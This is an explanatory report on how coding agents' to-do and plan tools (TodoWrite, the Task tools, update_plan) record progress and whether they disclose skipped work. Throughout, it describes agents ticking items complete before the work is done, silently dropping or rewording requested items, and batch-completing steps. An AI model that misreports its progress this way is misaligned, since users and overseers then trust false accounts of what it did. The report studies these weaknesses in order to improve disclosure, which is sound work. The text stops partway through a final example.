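# To-do lists and plan-update tools in coding agents as a way to disclose skipped work

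## What is a coding agent's to-do list, and what would it disclose?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming request. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a request has several parts, either agent can write a to-do list, which Codex calls a plan, show it to the user and tick off items as it works. The list seems an obvious place to check whether the agent has left something undone. OpenAI now generally turns this feature off by default, and Anthropic does so only on its newer models, according to Vaughan's *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) and Anthropic (2026).

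### The agent, the harness and the tool call

A language model on its own can only produce text. To change a file or run a test, it needs surrounding software, which developers call the harness. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, runs the tools, and shows the user the results. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes Claude Code and Codex as language models wrapped in a harness, and argues that in many applications the harness matters as much as the model.

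A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, giving the name of a tool and its inputs. For instance, it might name the shell tool and give a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times within a single user request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). It ends when the model stops calling tools and writes the final report, an ordinary message to the user that usually describes what the model did.

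In Bolin's account, the loop stops when the agent sends this message, without separately checking that the work is finished. His example happens to show the consequence. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the agent reports that it has added one. The user looks at the diagram and writes back that the bike shed is missing.

Most tool calls bring the model information from outside. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent asked to "fix the failing tests", which might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, using each result to decide what to do next. Codex offers the model its list tool, `update_plan`, alongside the shell, but a call to this tool contains the model's own steps and labels, and the harness displays what it receives. A "completed" label beside "run the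 test suite" therefore shows that the model wrote "completed", whereas a test failure returned by the shell shows that the test command failed.

### A request and its list

Suppose a user who maintains a web service asks a coding agent to add rate limiting to the login and password-reset endpoints, write tests for both, run the full test suite and update the documentation. An endpoint is an address at which the service accepts one kind of request. Rate limiting caps how many requests a client may send in a given time, which stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords in a row.

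Where the list tools are available, Claude generally makes a list for work that takes three or more distinct actions, or when the user hands over several items at once, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers. This request qualifies on both counts. The agent lists four items, and partway through the job the user sees something like this:

```
✓ add rate limiting
→ write tests
• run the test suite
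• update docs
```

The tick stands for the status `completed`, the arrow for `in_progress` and the dot for `pending`. Codex uses the same three statuses. So does the *Agent Plan* in Agent Client Protocol, an open standard that lets agents send their plans to the user's code editor.

Suppose the job goes wrong in two places. The agent adds a limit to the login endpoint and writes tests for it, but never changes the reset endpoint. Then it starts the full test run, which fails because no database is available. It updates the documentation and writes its final report.

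The four items omit the two endpoints named in the request, although they look like a fair summary of it. Both endpoints could have been named within the limit OpenAI set for Codex, which was five to seven words per step at most. "Add rate limiting to login and reset" is seven words long. The same instructions, which AGCodex, a spin-off of Codex, reproduces under its own product name, include sample plans that OpenAI labelled low-quality. The rate-limiting list resembles these plans, one of which reads "Add dark mode toggle", "Save preference", "Make styles look good".

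### Skipped work, and what happens to the items

*Skipped work* is anything the user asked for that the agent did not do, whether or not it was ever on the list. In the example, the skipped work is the limit on the reset endpoint, the tests for it, and a full test run that finishes.

An *open item* is one still marked `pending` or `in_progress`. Three of the four items above are open, which is normal in the middle of a job. If an item is still open after the final report, the agent either did not finish it or did not tick it off.

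A *blocked item* is one the agent cannot finish because of an error, a missing file or a decision it needs from the user. For example, "Run the test suite" becomes a blocked item if the database is missing. The agent can leave the item open, so the user sees it unticked. It can also mark the item completed, perhaps because it did run the command. This is a *premature checkmark*, a completed status on an item whose work is not fully done. Or the agent can delete the item, or rewrite it as "run the tests that need no database" and tick that. The original is then a *dropped item*, one that the agent deleted or rewrote before its work was done.

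An agent may drop an item without meaning to hide anything, because plans change as it learns more about the code. Agent Client Protocol explicitly lets agents add, remove or modify entries as they work. In Claude Code, deletion is the documented way for the model to clear an item it no longer needs. Some products mark abandoned items separately. Augment Code, another coding agent, has a fourth status, "cancelled", shown as a cross. Without such a status, an agent has to mark an abandoned item as finished, leave it marked as unfinished, or delete it.

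The tick beside "add rate limiting" is harder to classify. It is literally correct, since the agent did add rate limiting, but half of what the user wanted is missing. Because the item stands in for the user's request, the tick is a premature checkmark. An agent that checks its progress only against those three words will not notice the missing work.

### A reminder for the model, a display for the user

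Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, an earlier guide for developers, said that the list helps organize complex workflows and keeps users informed about progress.

The list's first job is to remind the model what work remains. A long session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. According to Vaughan, when no structured record survives compaction in Codex, the model starts repeating steps it has already completed. The companies' instructions to their models reflect the same concern. According to *Claude Code System Prompt*, a published copy of the product's instructions as of 9 December 2025, Anthropic warned the model that without the list tool "you may forget to do important tasks".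 When OpenAI first added `update_plan`, in a code change titled *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, it told the model to keep a plan "so you can follow your progress".

The list also lets the user see where the work stands. Anthropic's December 2025 instructions mention "giving the user visibility into your progress" alongside the reminder. The Codex instructions that AGCodex reproduces add that the harness displays the steps to the user, and they recommend the tool as a way to show that the model has understood the task.

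A to-do list can work well as a reminder to the model but poorly as a disclosure to the user. A reminder needs only the open items. *Todo List*, an unsigned comparison of to-do tools, describes an agent called Hermes whose harness gives the model back only the pending and in-progress items after compaction, because the completed ones would waste space and might cause repeated work. A user who wants to know what the agent skipped can easily see the open items, but also needs the completed items to be marked accurately. If an item is wrongly marked complete, the model loses a reminder and the user is misled about what was done.

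The two jobs also have different readers, and sometimes one of them is absent. When Codex runs as part of an automated process, nobody is watching the plan panel, so the plan updates disclose nothing to anyone at that moment. Vaughan counts the updates in such runs as pure waste, which seems too strong, because the model could still use them as a reminder.

The rest of this report is about the second job. It covers how much the list improves the agent's own work only where that affects what the user can learn from the list.

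### What it takes to disclose an omission

A disclosure device has to bring an omission to the user's attention, not just make the information available for the user to find. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result of a session to a file on the user's computer, so that file contains the full database error. The user can also open the project's password-reset code and see that it has no rate limit. But neither the file nor the code usefully discloses the omission, because the user would have to suspect a problem before looking.

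A to-do list could handle an omission like the missing database. If "run the test suite" stays open after the final report, a user who glances at the list will see that the test run needs attention. They won't see why, since none of the three usual statuses means "blocked", but they will have a reason to ask.

The skipped reset endpoint is much harder to notice. It has no item of its own on the list, so even an accurate status can't show that it is missing. The user could still find the gap by comparing the four items with the original request, which takes a few seconds, far less than reading the code. But they would have to make that comparison and wonder whether "add rate limiting" covers both endpoints. A more specific item, "add rate limiting to login", would have made the gap much easier to see. How much the list can disclose therefore depends heavily on how the agent words the items,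 before it marks any of them complete.

The agent could also disclose skipped work in its final report, by writing that it did not touch the reset endpoint and could not run the tests. If it did this reliably, the list would add little at the end of a job. But OpenAI instructs Codex to keep its final message very concise, no more than ten lines by default, and an agent that has overlooked the reset endpoint cannot report it. The list is also on the screen while the agent is still working, when mistakes are easy to correct.

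### Two expectations

The hope is that a live plan exposes gaps. GitHub (2026) makes a similar argument for Copilot CLI, its own coding agent, which lets the user review a plan before work starts. GitHub expects this to help users catch misunderstandings before any code exists. A live list would extend that benefit into the work itself, through the "real-time visibility" that Agent Client Protocol promises. The agent lists the parts of the job, and the user, who knows the request best, notices that a part is missing or that an item is never marked complete. In Claude Code, the user can then press Escape to stop the agent or type a correction while it works. If the agent has left out protection for the reset endpoint, for example, the user can easily ask for it a few minutes into the job, before an attacker finds the gap and the omission does more harm.

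GitHub's reasoning applies only partly to a live to-do list. In Copilot CLI, the user reviews the plan before telling the agent to start, so they have a natural moment to read it. A live list doesn't require approval, and it changes in a corner of the screen while the agent works, when the user may not be watching.

Sceptics expect the list to produce mostly checkmarks that reassure without evidence, because the same model writes the items, does the work and ticks them off. *Todo List* says one weakness of a checklist kept by the model is that it "can be marked complete too early", and adds that agents often treat written code as finished work. It offers no measurements for either point, but the concern is plausible. OpenAI's instructions even allow Codex to mark every step completed together after a single pass through the work. That is reasonable if the pass did complete everything, but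 the user then gets four ticks at once and no view of the progress between them. If the sceptics are right, the list could be worse than no list, because a user who sees four ticks feels no need to open the reset code or ask how the tests went, as they might have done without a list.

These expectations differ on how often a completed status is false and whether users who have the list in view notice what is missing, both of which researchers can measure. They can be true together, even within one session. If the agent leaves "run the test suite" open and ticks the other three items, the user learns that something is wrong with the tests but also becomes more confident that both endpoints have a rate limit.

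## How do TodoWrite, the Task tools and update_plan work?

Codex has one list tool, `update_plan`, while Claude Code first had TodoWrite and then replaced it with the Task tools. The tools differ in how much the model has to send to change one item's status, which affects how easily someone can later find out what the model edited or removed. In the published code and documentation, none of them checks by default that work marked "completed" was done.

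### One status change, from the model to the screen

Suppose the agent in the rate-limiting example has just written its tests and is about to run the full suite. It has to tick "write tests" and move the arrow to "run the test suite". In Codex, the model does this by calling `update_plan` with an input like this:

```json
{
  "explanation": "Tests written, starting the full run",
  "plan": [
    {"step": "Add rate limiting", "status": "completed"},
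    {"step": "Write tests", "status": "completed"},
    {"step": "Run the test suite", "status": "in_progress"},
    {"step": "Update docs", "status": "pending"}
  ]
}
```

Only two statuses have changed since the previous call, but the model sends all four steps again.

In AGCodex's *plan_tool.rs*, the function that receives this call checks the format of the input, passes the plan to the user interface and returns "Plan updated" to the model. According to a programmer's comment above it, the function "doesn't do anything useful", but its input is useful because it gives the model a structured way to record a plan that other programs can read and display. The comment leaves open how writing a plan affects the model's performance.

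In the first version of the tool, which OpenAI added in *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, Codex then prints a 20-character progress bar, the number of completed steps out of the total, any explanation, and the numbered steps with status icons. The bar counts every step equally, so in a four-step plan, marking "write tests" complete fills another five characters, however good the tests are. It also counts only the steps in the latest plan. If three of the four steps are complete and the model drops the fourth, the display goes from 3/4 to 3/3 and the bar fills up, although the agent has done no more work.

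Claude Code's Task tools take a different route to the same tick. The model has already created four numbered items, so it only needs to name the one that changes:

```json
{"taskId": "2", "status": "completed"}
```

It sends this input to `TaskUpdate`, and a second call sets item 3 to `in_progress`. Claude Code changes the stored item and returns its old and new status. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also corrects some small mistakes in the call before it runs the tool, such as `task_id` instead of `taskId`.

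The user can press Ctrl+T to show or hide the list. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that the display shows at most five tasks at a time, and that the user has to ask Claude for the full list if it is longer. The four items in the example all fit, but on a job with nine items, an unfinished one may not be visible.

### What each tool records

The three tools store different amounts of information about an item.

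| | TodoWrite | Task tools | update_plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an item | `content`, `activeForm` | `subject`, `description`, optional `activeForm` | `step` |
| Statuses | pending, in_progress, completed | the same three, plus "deleted" in an update | pending, in_progress, completed |
| Item ID | none | yes | none |
| What one call changes | the whole list | one item | the whole plan |
| How the model removes an item | leaves it out of the next list | sets its status to "deleted" | leaves it out of the next plan |
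| Result of a call that succeeds | the old list and the new list | the ID for a new item; the changed fields and any status change for an update | "Plan updated" |

In TodoWrite, `content` is the item written as an instruction, such as "Run the test suite", and `activeForm` is the item written as an activity, such as "Running the test suite". A display can show `activeForm` while the agent works on the item. The sample display code in Anthropic's earlier developer guide puts a tick beside completed items, a wrench beside the current one and a red cross beside pending ones, so an item the agent hasn't started looks as if it has failed.

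The Task tools split the work of TodoWrite among four tools. `TaskCreate` adds an item, `TaskUpdate` changes one, `TaskGet` returns one item in full and `TaskList` returns a summary of them all. `TaskCreate` has no status field, and every new item starts as pending. A model must therefore make at least two calls to add an item and mark it as completed, whereas one call to TodoWrite or `update_plan` can do both.

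The `description` field could record that the skipped reset endpoint was part of the task. Anthropic asks the model to put context and acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished work must satisfy) there. The agent could give an item the subject "Add rate limiting" and the description "Limit both the login and the password-reset endpoints", which includes the detail the user needs. But Anthropic's field reference shows that `TaskList` leaves descriptions out of its summary, and the progress display that Anthropic describes for developers uses the subject and `activeForm`. A careful description therefore helps the model more than it helps a user who reads only the short labels.

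The Task tools also have `blocks` and `blockedBy` fields, which record that one item on the list has to wait for another. For example, "Run the test suite" could be blocked by "Write tests". The fields can only refer to items on the list, so the agent can't record a missing database in `blockedBy` unless it first creates an item such as "Start the database".

In Codex, the agent could report the missing database in the `explanation` field, which the interface prints as a note above the steps. OpenAI originally instructed the model to use this field when the plan changes. But the field is optional, so the agent can drop a step from the plan without giving a reason.

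### Tracing an edit or a deletion

If the test run fails because there is no database and the agent removes "Run the test suite" from the list, the tool determines what trace of the item remains.

With TodoWrite, the model deletes an item by sending a new list without it. The call doesn't mark the deletion, but the result contains both the old and new lists, so a program can compare them to find the missing item. Rewording is harder to detect because items have no IDs. If "Run the test suite" becomes "Run the tests that need no database", the comparison shows one item gone and another in its place, and a program can't determine whether the model reworded the item or replaced it with a different one.

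`update_plan` returns only "Plan updated", so anyone looking for the dropped step has to go back to the previous call. The first version of Codex made this fairly easy for a user at the screen, because it added each plan to the conversation history instead of redrawing a single list. The user could scroll up and find the earlier plan with four steps.

With the Task tools, the model has to delete the item explicitly:

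```json
{"taskId": "3", "status": "deleted"}
```

The Task tools leave the clearest trace of the three. A program can search a session for every deletion and check whether the item had been completed. It can also trace edits, because an item keeps its ID when its wording changes. The result of an edit lists the changed fields but not the old text, so the program has to find that text in an earlier call.

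Making this history readable still takes some programming. Claude Code assigns an item's ID after the model creates the item, so the ID appears in the result, not the original call. Anthropic notes that its simplest sample log omits this ID. Such a log might show that task 3 was deleted without showing that task 3 was the test run.

The history is also in the session record, not in the stored list. In a Chinese-language blog post, *对Claude Code移除TodoWrite 并引入TaskCreate机制的思考* ("Thoughts on Claude Code removing TodoWrite and introducing TaskCreate"), a Claude Code user printed task files from his own computer. Each item had its own small file with its text, current status and dependencies, but the files he printed contained no earlier statuses or times. `TaskGet` and `TaskList` also can't return an item with the status "deleted".

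Of the three, the Task tools are the most useful to an investigator who already suspects that something is missing. They help a user who is just watching much less, because a list of four items becomes a list of three and the remaining items look normal.

The main arguments for editing items one at a time were saving tokens and preventing data loss, rather than traceability. *Claude Code Digest* (pricci1, 2026), a summary of changes to Anthropic's documentation, reports that rewriting the whole list wasted tokens, the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for, and risked losing data when several agents shared a list. If two agents each send a full list, the later one can erase the other's changes. LangChain, a company that makes a toolkit for building agents, has a list tool that also replaces the whole list. Its *TodoListMiddleware* allows only one call to the tool per model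 turn, because with two simultaneous calls it would be unclear which list to keep.

### What the harness checks before it accepts "completed"

In the Codex code, the harness checks the form of an update_plan call but not the work itself. The call must contain a plan, and every step must have text and a status. Hanzo, another project derived from Codex, has a similar definition in *plan_tool.rs*, which accepts only the three known statuses and rejects calls with unknown fields. The harness returns an error if the model writes "done" instead of "completed", but it accepts "completed" even if the test run crashed.

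The function in AGCodex doesn't read the previous plan, so it can't detect that a step has disappeared or gone straight from pending to completed. It also doesn't enforce the only rule about statuses in the tool's description, which is that at most one step can be in progress at a time. A later version of the function from OpenAI still sends the model the fixed text "Plan updated" and a success marker, whether or not the model's statuses are accurate.

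So in the example, the harness might return the database error and, seconds later, accept a plan that marks "Run the test suite" as completed. The step is a short piece of text with no link to the command, and the harness would have to work out that the text refers to that command before it could reject the update. "Write tests" would be harder to check, because someone has to judge how many tests are enough.

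The evidence for Claude Code is somewhat weaker because it comes from documentation instead of source code, but it supports the same conclusion. `TaskUpdate` has no dedicated field for evidence, such as a test result or a list of changed files. The model could put such things in the free-form `metadata` field, but Anthropic describes no check that reads them. The result can include an error, but the checks Anthropic mentions concern the form of the call. For instance, Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* lists a fix for a bug in which `TaskUpdate` reported that it had added a dependency on a task that did not exist. That check establishes whether another task is on the list, not whether anyone has done the work.

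The one exception is a hook that Claude Code has offered since February 2026. If the user sets it up, it runs their own program when the agent completes a task, and that program can refuse the completion.

Anthropic's sample code for applications built on Claude Code prints a new task status as soon as the model calls one of the Task tools, without waiting for the result. An application that copied this code would report an item as completed even if Claude Code then rejected the call.

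Other tools follow the same pattern. LangChain's function, which Supermodel's *write_todos()* reproduces, stores the list and sends it back to the model as text. The agent toolkit atloop checks that each item has its three fields and a valid status. Pixir, another agent, allows its `update_plan` tool even in read-only mode, because the tool changes no files and runs no commands. An agent can therefore mark every item complete without touching the project.

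### From a first experiment to a standard feature

Claude Code was the first to get a to-do list. Anthropic added it on 30 April 2025, about three weeks before the product became generally available, to help Claude "stay on track and be more organized", according to Anthropic's release notes (2026).

OpenAI added `update_plan` to Codex later that year in pull request 1753, a proposed change to the program's code. OpenAI switched the tool on in the interactive terminal program, and the developers noted that the prompt still needed work. The tool became available in automated runs later, in September 2025, when Dylan (2025), in *[exec] add include-plan-tool flag and print it nicely (#3461)* added it as an option that was off by default. The same change replaced a raw printout of the plan with the tick, arrow and dot that the rate-limiting example uses.

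A month later, OpenAI's *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)* removed the settings for turning the plan tool off and made Codex offer it to the model in every session. This included code reviews, where OpenAI had disabled the tool on purpose.

Anthropic replaced TodoWrite in stages. It released the Task tools on 22 January 2026, in version 2.1.16 according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.16*. The next day it added a setting that let users keep the old list for a while, and Thariq, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, announced the change on X. The Chinese-language post quotes and summarizes his reasons. Claude "already knew what it needed to do for smaller tasks", so it no longer needed TodoWrite for those. But longer projects had steps that depended on each other, and Anthropic wanted several agents or sessions to share one list.

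Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works on it separately. The blogger also noticed that a subagent can read the to-do items and change their statuses with the Task tools, whereas usually only the main agent handled the list with TodoWrite. This could make the list more accurate, since the agent that did the work can tick it off, but it also means that more than one agent can tick an item by mistake. The blogger doubted that the change would improve Claude Code much, and worried that weaker models would confuse the new tools with the existing tool for starting subagents, which was called Task.

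The ability to delete a task came on 27 January, five days after the release. Claude Code then had both systems for several months. An archived copy of the tool reference from April 2026 shows that Anthropic offered the Task tools in interactive sessions and TodoWrite everywhere else, including in its software development kit, which developers use to build their own agents. In May, version 2.1.142 made the Task tools the default there too. In August, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) reported that Claude Code no longer offered them by default on newer models, and Vaughan dates the equivalent change in Codex to 31 August.

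### Copies and a common format

By then the design had spread beyond the two companies. LangChain's `write_todos` has the same three statuses as TodoWrite and largely the same instructions. The instructions for both say the list helps the model "demonstrate thoroughness to the user", as Supermodel's *todo.py* shows for LangChain's version. That is an awkward purpose for a list used to disclose skipped work, because a fully ticked list looks more thorough than one that shows a skipped task. The coding agent CodeBuddy later split its single task tool into separate tools for creating, reading, updating and listing tasks, as Anthropic had done.

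Agent Client Protocol gives such lists a common format, in which each entry has a text, a status and a priority of high, medium or low. The protocol requires the agent to send the complete plan with every update, and the user's code editor to replace the old plan with the new one. Because each update rewrites the whole list, deletions are hard to trace, and an editor can follow the protocol without showing the user that a step was removed.

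A newer part of the standard, proposed by anna239 in *Plan Operations Support*, gives each plan an ID, so an agent can keep several plans at once, and lets the agent remove a whole plan. Individual entries have no IDs, so an editor still can't track a step if its wording changes. The proposal also allows plans written as ordinary text with checkboxes, which have no separate status field.

For disclosure, the more useful addition in version 2 of Agent Client Protocol is a "cancelled" status like Augment Code's. Agents aren't required to use it, so one that gives up on the test run can still leave that step out of its next update, and the editor will then show only the other three steps.

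## When may an agent mark an item complete, and what must it do when blocked?

The harness accepts any correctly formatted status, so what counts as "complete" depends on the model's instructions. Anthropic's instructions are fairly strict about this, while OpenAI's instructions for Codex deal mostly with when to update the plan. Neither company gave its list tool a status for items the agent couldn't finish, and OpenAI later published a rule about blocked items that agents can't express with its tool.

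### Anthropic's rules for TodoWrite

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's instructions, but parts of them are visible while the program runs (*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, 2025), so the rules are known mainly from copies that users have posted. *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code* (calvinfo, 2025) reproduces the TodoWrite instructions from a session on 13 June 2025.

The central rule is "ONLY mark a task as completed when you have FULLY accomplished it". Anthropic adds that the model must never mark an item completed if tests are failing, the implementation is partial, it has unresolved errors, or it couldn't find files or dependencies it needed.

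A blocked agent must leave the item `in_progress` and create a new item that describes what someone needs to resolve. If the database is missing, it would leave "run the test suite" open and add something like "start a test database". This is a good rule for disclosure because the list then shows what caused the problem.

Other rules require the model to set an item to `in_progress` before starting the work, keep only one item in progress at a time, and finish current items before starting new ones. It must also mark each item completed as soon as it is done, rather than saving up several completions. Anthropic repeated this last rule in its general instructions, calling it "critical". *Claude Code System Prompt* shows that the same sentence was still there in December 2025.

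Finally, the model should remove items that are no longer relevant "from the list entirely".

One of Anthropic's sample lists shows how much the wording of an item matters. A user asks for a dark mode toggle and wants the agent to run the tests and the build at the end. The last item is "Run tests and build process, addressing any failures or errors that occur". An agent can't honestly tick that after a failed run, but it could more easily tick "Run the test suite", the item in the rate-limiting example.

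### OpenAI's rules for update_plan

Under OpenAI's first rules, in *Initial planning tool*, exactly one step should be `in_progress` until everything is done. The model should update the plan whenever it finishes a step, and include an explanation if the plan changes. When all steps are complete, it should make a last call with every step marked `completed`. These rules include no instruction for a step that fails.

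OpenAI added more rules for its model GPT-5.1 in a code change titled *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1*. The model may not move an item straight from pending to completed, and it may not "batch-complete multiple items after the fact". If its understanding of the job changes, it must update the plan before it continues. By the end of its turn, every item must be completed or "explicitly canceled/deferred". Tech Dev Notes, a website that reproduces the files in Codex releases, shows the same text in version 0.152.0.

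However, OpenAI left in place the previous paragraph, which allows nearly the opposite. If the model has completed all the steps in a single implementation pass, it "can simply mark all the planned steps as completed". Any pending steps would then jump to completed in a batch. Perhaps OpenAI meant this as an exception to the newer rules, but the instructions don't make that clear. A user who sees four ticks appear at once can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions or broke them.

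OpenAI also tells the model in Codex not to plan anything it can't do. The example in the first version was merging its own pull requests, and the GPT-5.1 instructions add "don't try to test things that you can't test". This is sensible for a working plan, since an impossible step would stay open forever. But if the agent discovers before writing the plan that there is no database, under this rule it should leave out the full test run, even though the user asked for it. The user then sees a plan without that step, and the agent can mark every item complete.

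### Evidence, timing and judgement

The table compares the TodoWrite rules of June 2025 with the Codex rules for GPT-5.1. The last column lists what an agent needs to follow each rule.

| | TodoWrite | `update_plan` | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an item is complete | When the agent has "fully accomplished" it | When it is "done" | Judgement |
| What rules out completion | Failing tests, partial implementation, unresolved errors, missing files or dependencies | No stated cases | Evidence, except that "partial" needs judgement |
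| Blocked item | Stays `in_progress`, and a new item describes the obstacle | No specific rule | Judgement |
| Items in progress | Only one | Exactly one | Timing |
| Starting an item | Mark it `in_progress` before the work begins | Never go from pending straight to completed | Timing |
| Several completions at once | Forbidden | Forbidden, but also allowed after a single pass | Timing |
| Item no longer wanted | Remove it entirely | Change the plan and explain why | Judgement |
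| End of the job | No rule about open items | Every item completed, canceled or deferred | Judgement |

The timing rules are the easiest to check because a program could find every violation from the sequence of calls. But an agent can follow them all without doing any of the work, so checking them gives the least information about the work itself.

Only TodoWrite's list of cases where an agent must not mark an item complete refers to evidence, and that evidence can only block completion. An agent that has seen a test fail must leave the item open, but the rule about failing tests doesn't stop an agent that hasn't run any tests from marking it complete.

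In June 2025 Anthropic partly covered this gap elsewhere in the instructions by telling the model to verify its solution with tests if possible. It also said that after completing a task the model "MUST" run any lint and type-check commands it had been given, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Neither instruction appears in the December copy of the general prompt.

OpenAI asks for less checking in some settings. The GPT-5.1 instructions suggest that the model consider running tests after finishing its work. But when Codex runs in a mode where the user approves commands, the model should by default hold off on tests until the user is ready to finalize the work, because tests take time, though it can offer to run them. A Codex agent may therefore mark "add rate limiting" complete without testing anything and still follow its instructions. The user in the example asked for a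 full test run, so this default shouldn't apply there.

Ticking items promptly can also conflict with checking them carefully. In the rate-limiting list, the code is the first item and the test run is the third, so an agent that ticks each item as soon as it finishes will tick "add rate limiting" before the tests show whether the code works. If the tests then fail because of the new limit, the first tick was premature even though the agent updated the list on time.

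The TodoWrite and Codex rules don't cover reopening a completed item in that situation. LangChain tells its model not to change previously completed tasks, so an agent that finds the missing reset endpoint late in the job would have to add a new item for it. The user may notice a new item more easily than a tick disappearing from an old one, but the misleading tick stays on the list.

### Blocked items that look busy

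Under Anthropic's rule, an arrow can mean that the agent is working on an item now or that it has hit an obstacle and moved on. The user can't tell which while the agent is running. After the final report, nothing is in progress, so the arrow becomes more useful.

The rule that a blocked item must stay in progress also conflicts with two of Anthropic's timing rules, which allow only one item in progress and require the agent to complete current items before it starts new ones. Read literally, the rules require the agent to stop once the test run is blocked, because it can't begin "update docs" or even "start a test database", the item it created to remove the obstacle.

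To continue, the agent has to break one of these rules. It could mark two items as in progress, which does little harm, or set the test run back to `pending`, which makes it look as if the agent never tried. LangChain's instructions reduce this problem by allowing several items in progress when they are unrelated and can run in parallel. The agent could then update the documentation while the test run stays in progress.

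A separate status would be simpler, and some other agents have one. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has had two designs. *Todo tool (`write_todos`)* describes the first, which adds "cancelled" for items that turn out to be unnecessary. A newer set of tools, described in *Tracker tools (`tracker_*`)*, uses the statuses "open", "in_progress", "blocked" and "closed". Docker's *Todo Tool*, however, uses the same three statuses as Claude Code and Codex.

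The newer design adds a blocked status but no longer has a cancelled one, so a closed item may have been either finished or abandoned. It's unclear whether "blocked" covers obstacles like the missing database, because the documentation uses the word for tasks that depend on other tasks, as the `blockedBy` field does in Claude Code.

*Task Management*, the documentation for a smaller agent project, comes closest to naming skipped work. It defines "cancelled" as "Skipped or blocked (with reason)". But its list tool only has fields for the item's text, status and priority, so the agent would have to write the reason into the text. The definition also uses one label for two situations that may need different responses from the user, who may need to start a database, for example, if the agent was blocked, but may want to object if the agent chose to skip the work.

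### Deleting what is "no longer relevant"

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude creates a to-do item, activates it, completes it when the task "finishes successfully", and removes it if it is no longer needed. The documentation lists no stage for a task that failed or that the agent decided against.

Removing outdated items often makes the list more accurate. Suppose the agent plans to write its own rate limiter, then finds that the project already has a suitable one. An item like "write request counter" is now misleading, and the user loses nothing when the agent removes it.

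But suppose the agent decides that the documentation doesn't need to change, because the endpoints still have the same addresses, and deletes "update docs" as no longer relevant. The user asked for that update and might want to warn other programmers that their requests can now fail. The deletion hides a decision that the user would probably have overruled. Anthropic's rule doesn't distinguish between steps the agent thought of and work the user requested, and it doesn't require the agent to give a reason.

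OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.1 are better on this point. The model has to explain a changed plan in the call to `update_plan`, and it should also mention the change in its next message or in the final recap. OpenAI gives the example of a model that promised a helper function but made a smaller edit instead. If the rule covers a change that minor, it also covers a dropped documentation update.

### "Fully accomplished" without a test

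Anthropic's standard is clearest when a test exists and fails. "Update docs" has no test, so the agent has to judge whether the new text is complete. In the example, the agent wrote the tests for "Add rate limiting" itself and covered only the login endpoint, so they could all pass even if the reset endpoint has no limit.

One of Anthropic's sample lists has this weakness. A user says their web application is slow to display pages. The agent examines the code and lists five improvements, such as loading images more efficiently and drawing only part of a long list. The agent includes no item for measuring the speed afterwards, so it could complete all five and leave the application almost as slow as before.

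LangChain, whose toolkit is also for agents that don't write code, removed failing tests from its list of cases in which an agent may not mark an item complete. It added "Quality standards haven't been met", without specifying any standards. The rule now covers more kinds of work, but the agent has to decide each time what the standards are.

OpenAI suggests that users supply the missing definition. Codex automatically reads a project's standing instructions from AGENTS.md, and OpenAI recommends that this file include "What done means and how to verify work". OpenAI's *Prompting* similarly advises users to give the agent steps for validating a feature. In the example, the user could have written that a client must get an error after five failed attempts at either endpoint. That would give "fully accomplished" a definite meaning and make the reset endpoint much harder to overlook. But the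 user has to think of the omission in advance, and a user who can do that needs the list less.

### OpenAI's instruction to close every item

OpenAI has published a much better rule for blocked items. It appears in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers who use that model in their own software, as part of a recommended prompt. Under the heading "Plan closure", OpenAI tells the model that before it finishes it must "reconcile every previously stated intention/TODO/plan". The model marks each one in one of three ways:

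- Done
- Blocked, "with a one‑sentence reason and a targeted question"
- Cancelled, with a reason

The agent must not end with any item pending or in progress. If it created the items through a tool, it must also update their statuses there.

The guide has no date, but *The Official Codex Prompting Guide* (2026) described the rule on 10 April 2026. OpenAI announced GPT‑5.3‑Codex on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The rule may be older than that model, because OpenAI says the recommended prompt began as the default prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

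For a user who wants to find skipped work, this is the most useful instruction in either company's rules. It separates work the agent couldn't do from work it decided not to do. The question also gives the user an easy way to restart the work. The instruction covers anything the agent said it would do, including promises in ordinary messages that never became plan items.

`update_plan` still had only its original three statuses, as the April article also notes. The model can't mark a step blocked or cancelled, and the rule forbids it to leave the step pending or in progress. It can only mark the step completed before the work is done or drop it from the plan.

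The rule can still work if the model puts the labels in its final report, which is probably what OpenAI intended. But a user who looks only at the plan would learn less than under Anthropic's rule, which leaves the arrow on the blocked test run.

In the same prompt, OpenAI tells the model to show plan changes only through the tool and not to send messages about them mid-turn. So if the agent drops a step halfway through a job, the plan is the only place the user should expect to learn of it before the final report.

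Under a companion rule, "Promise discipline", the model should not commit to tests or broad rewrites unless it will do them now. Otherwise, it should label them as optional "Next steps" and leave them out of the plan. This limits the plan to work the model intends to do, but applying the rule to requested work would mislead the user. For example, a full test run that the user asked for would appear at the end as a suggestion.

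Plan closure also has a more basic weakness, because the model compares its work with its own earlier statements. In the example, the agent never said that it would limit the reset endpoint, so it has nothing to reconcile. Accomplish's *Complete Task* describes a tool that addresses this more directly. The agent must call it at the end of every job, mark the result as success, blocked or partial, and restate the original request, which the developers included to force a review. If the work is blocked or partial, the agent also lists what remains. One status for a whole job is crude, but an agent that has to write out "login and password-reset endpoints" has another chance to notice that it changed only one of them.

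### The failed test run under each set of rules

Suppose the agent in the rate-limiting example notices the database error and tries to follow its instructions. Under the GPT-5.1 rules, it should first try to fix the error on its own, perhaps by starting a database. The lists differ if that doesn't work.

With TodoWrite, the missing database counts as both an unresolved error and a missing dependency, so the agent can't tick the test run. The user would see something like this at the end:

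```
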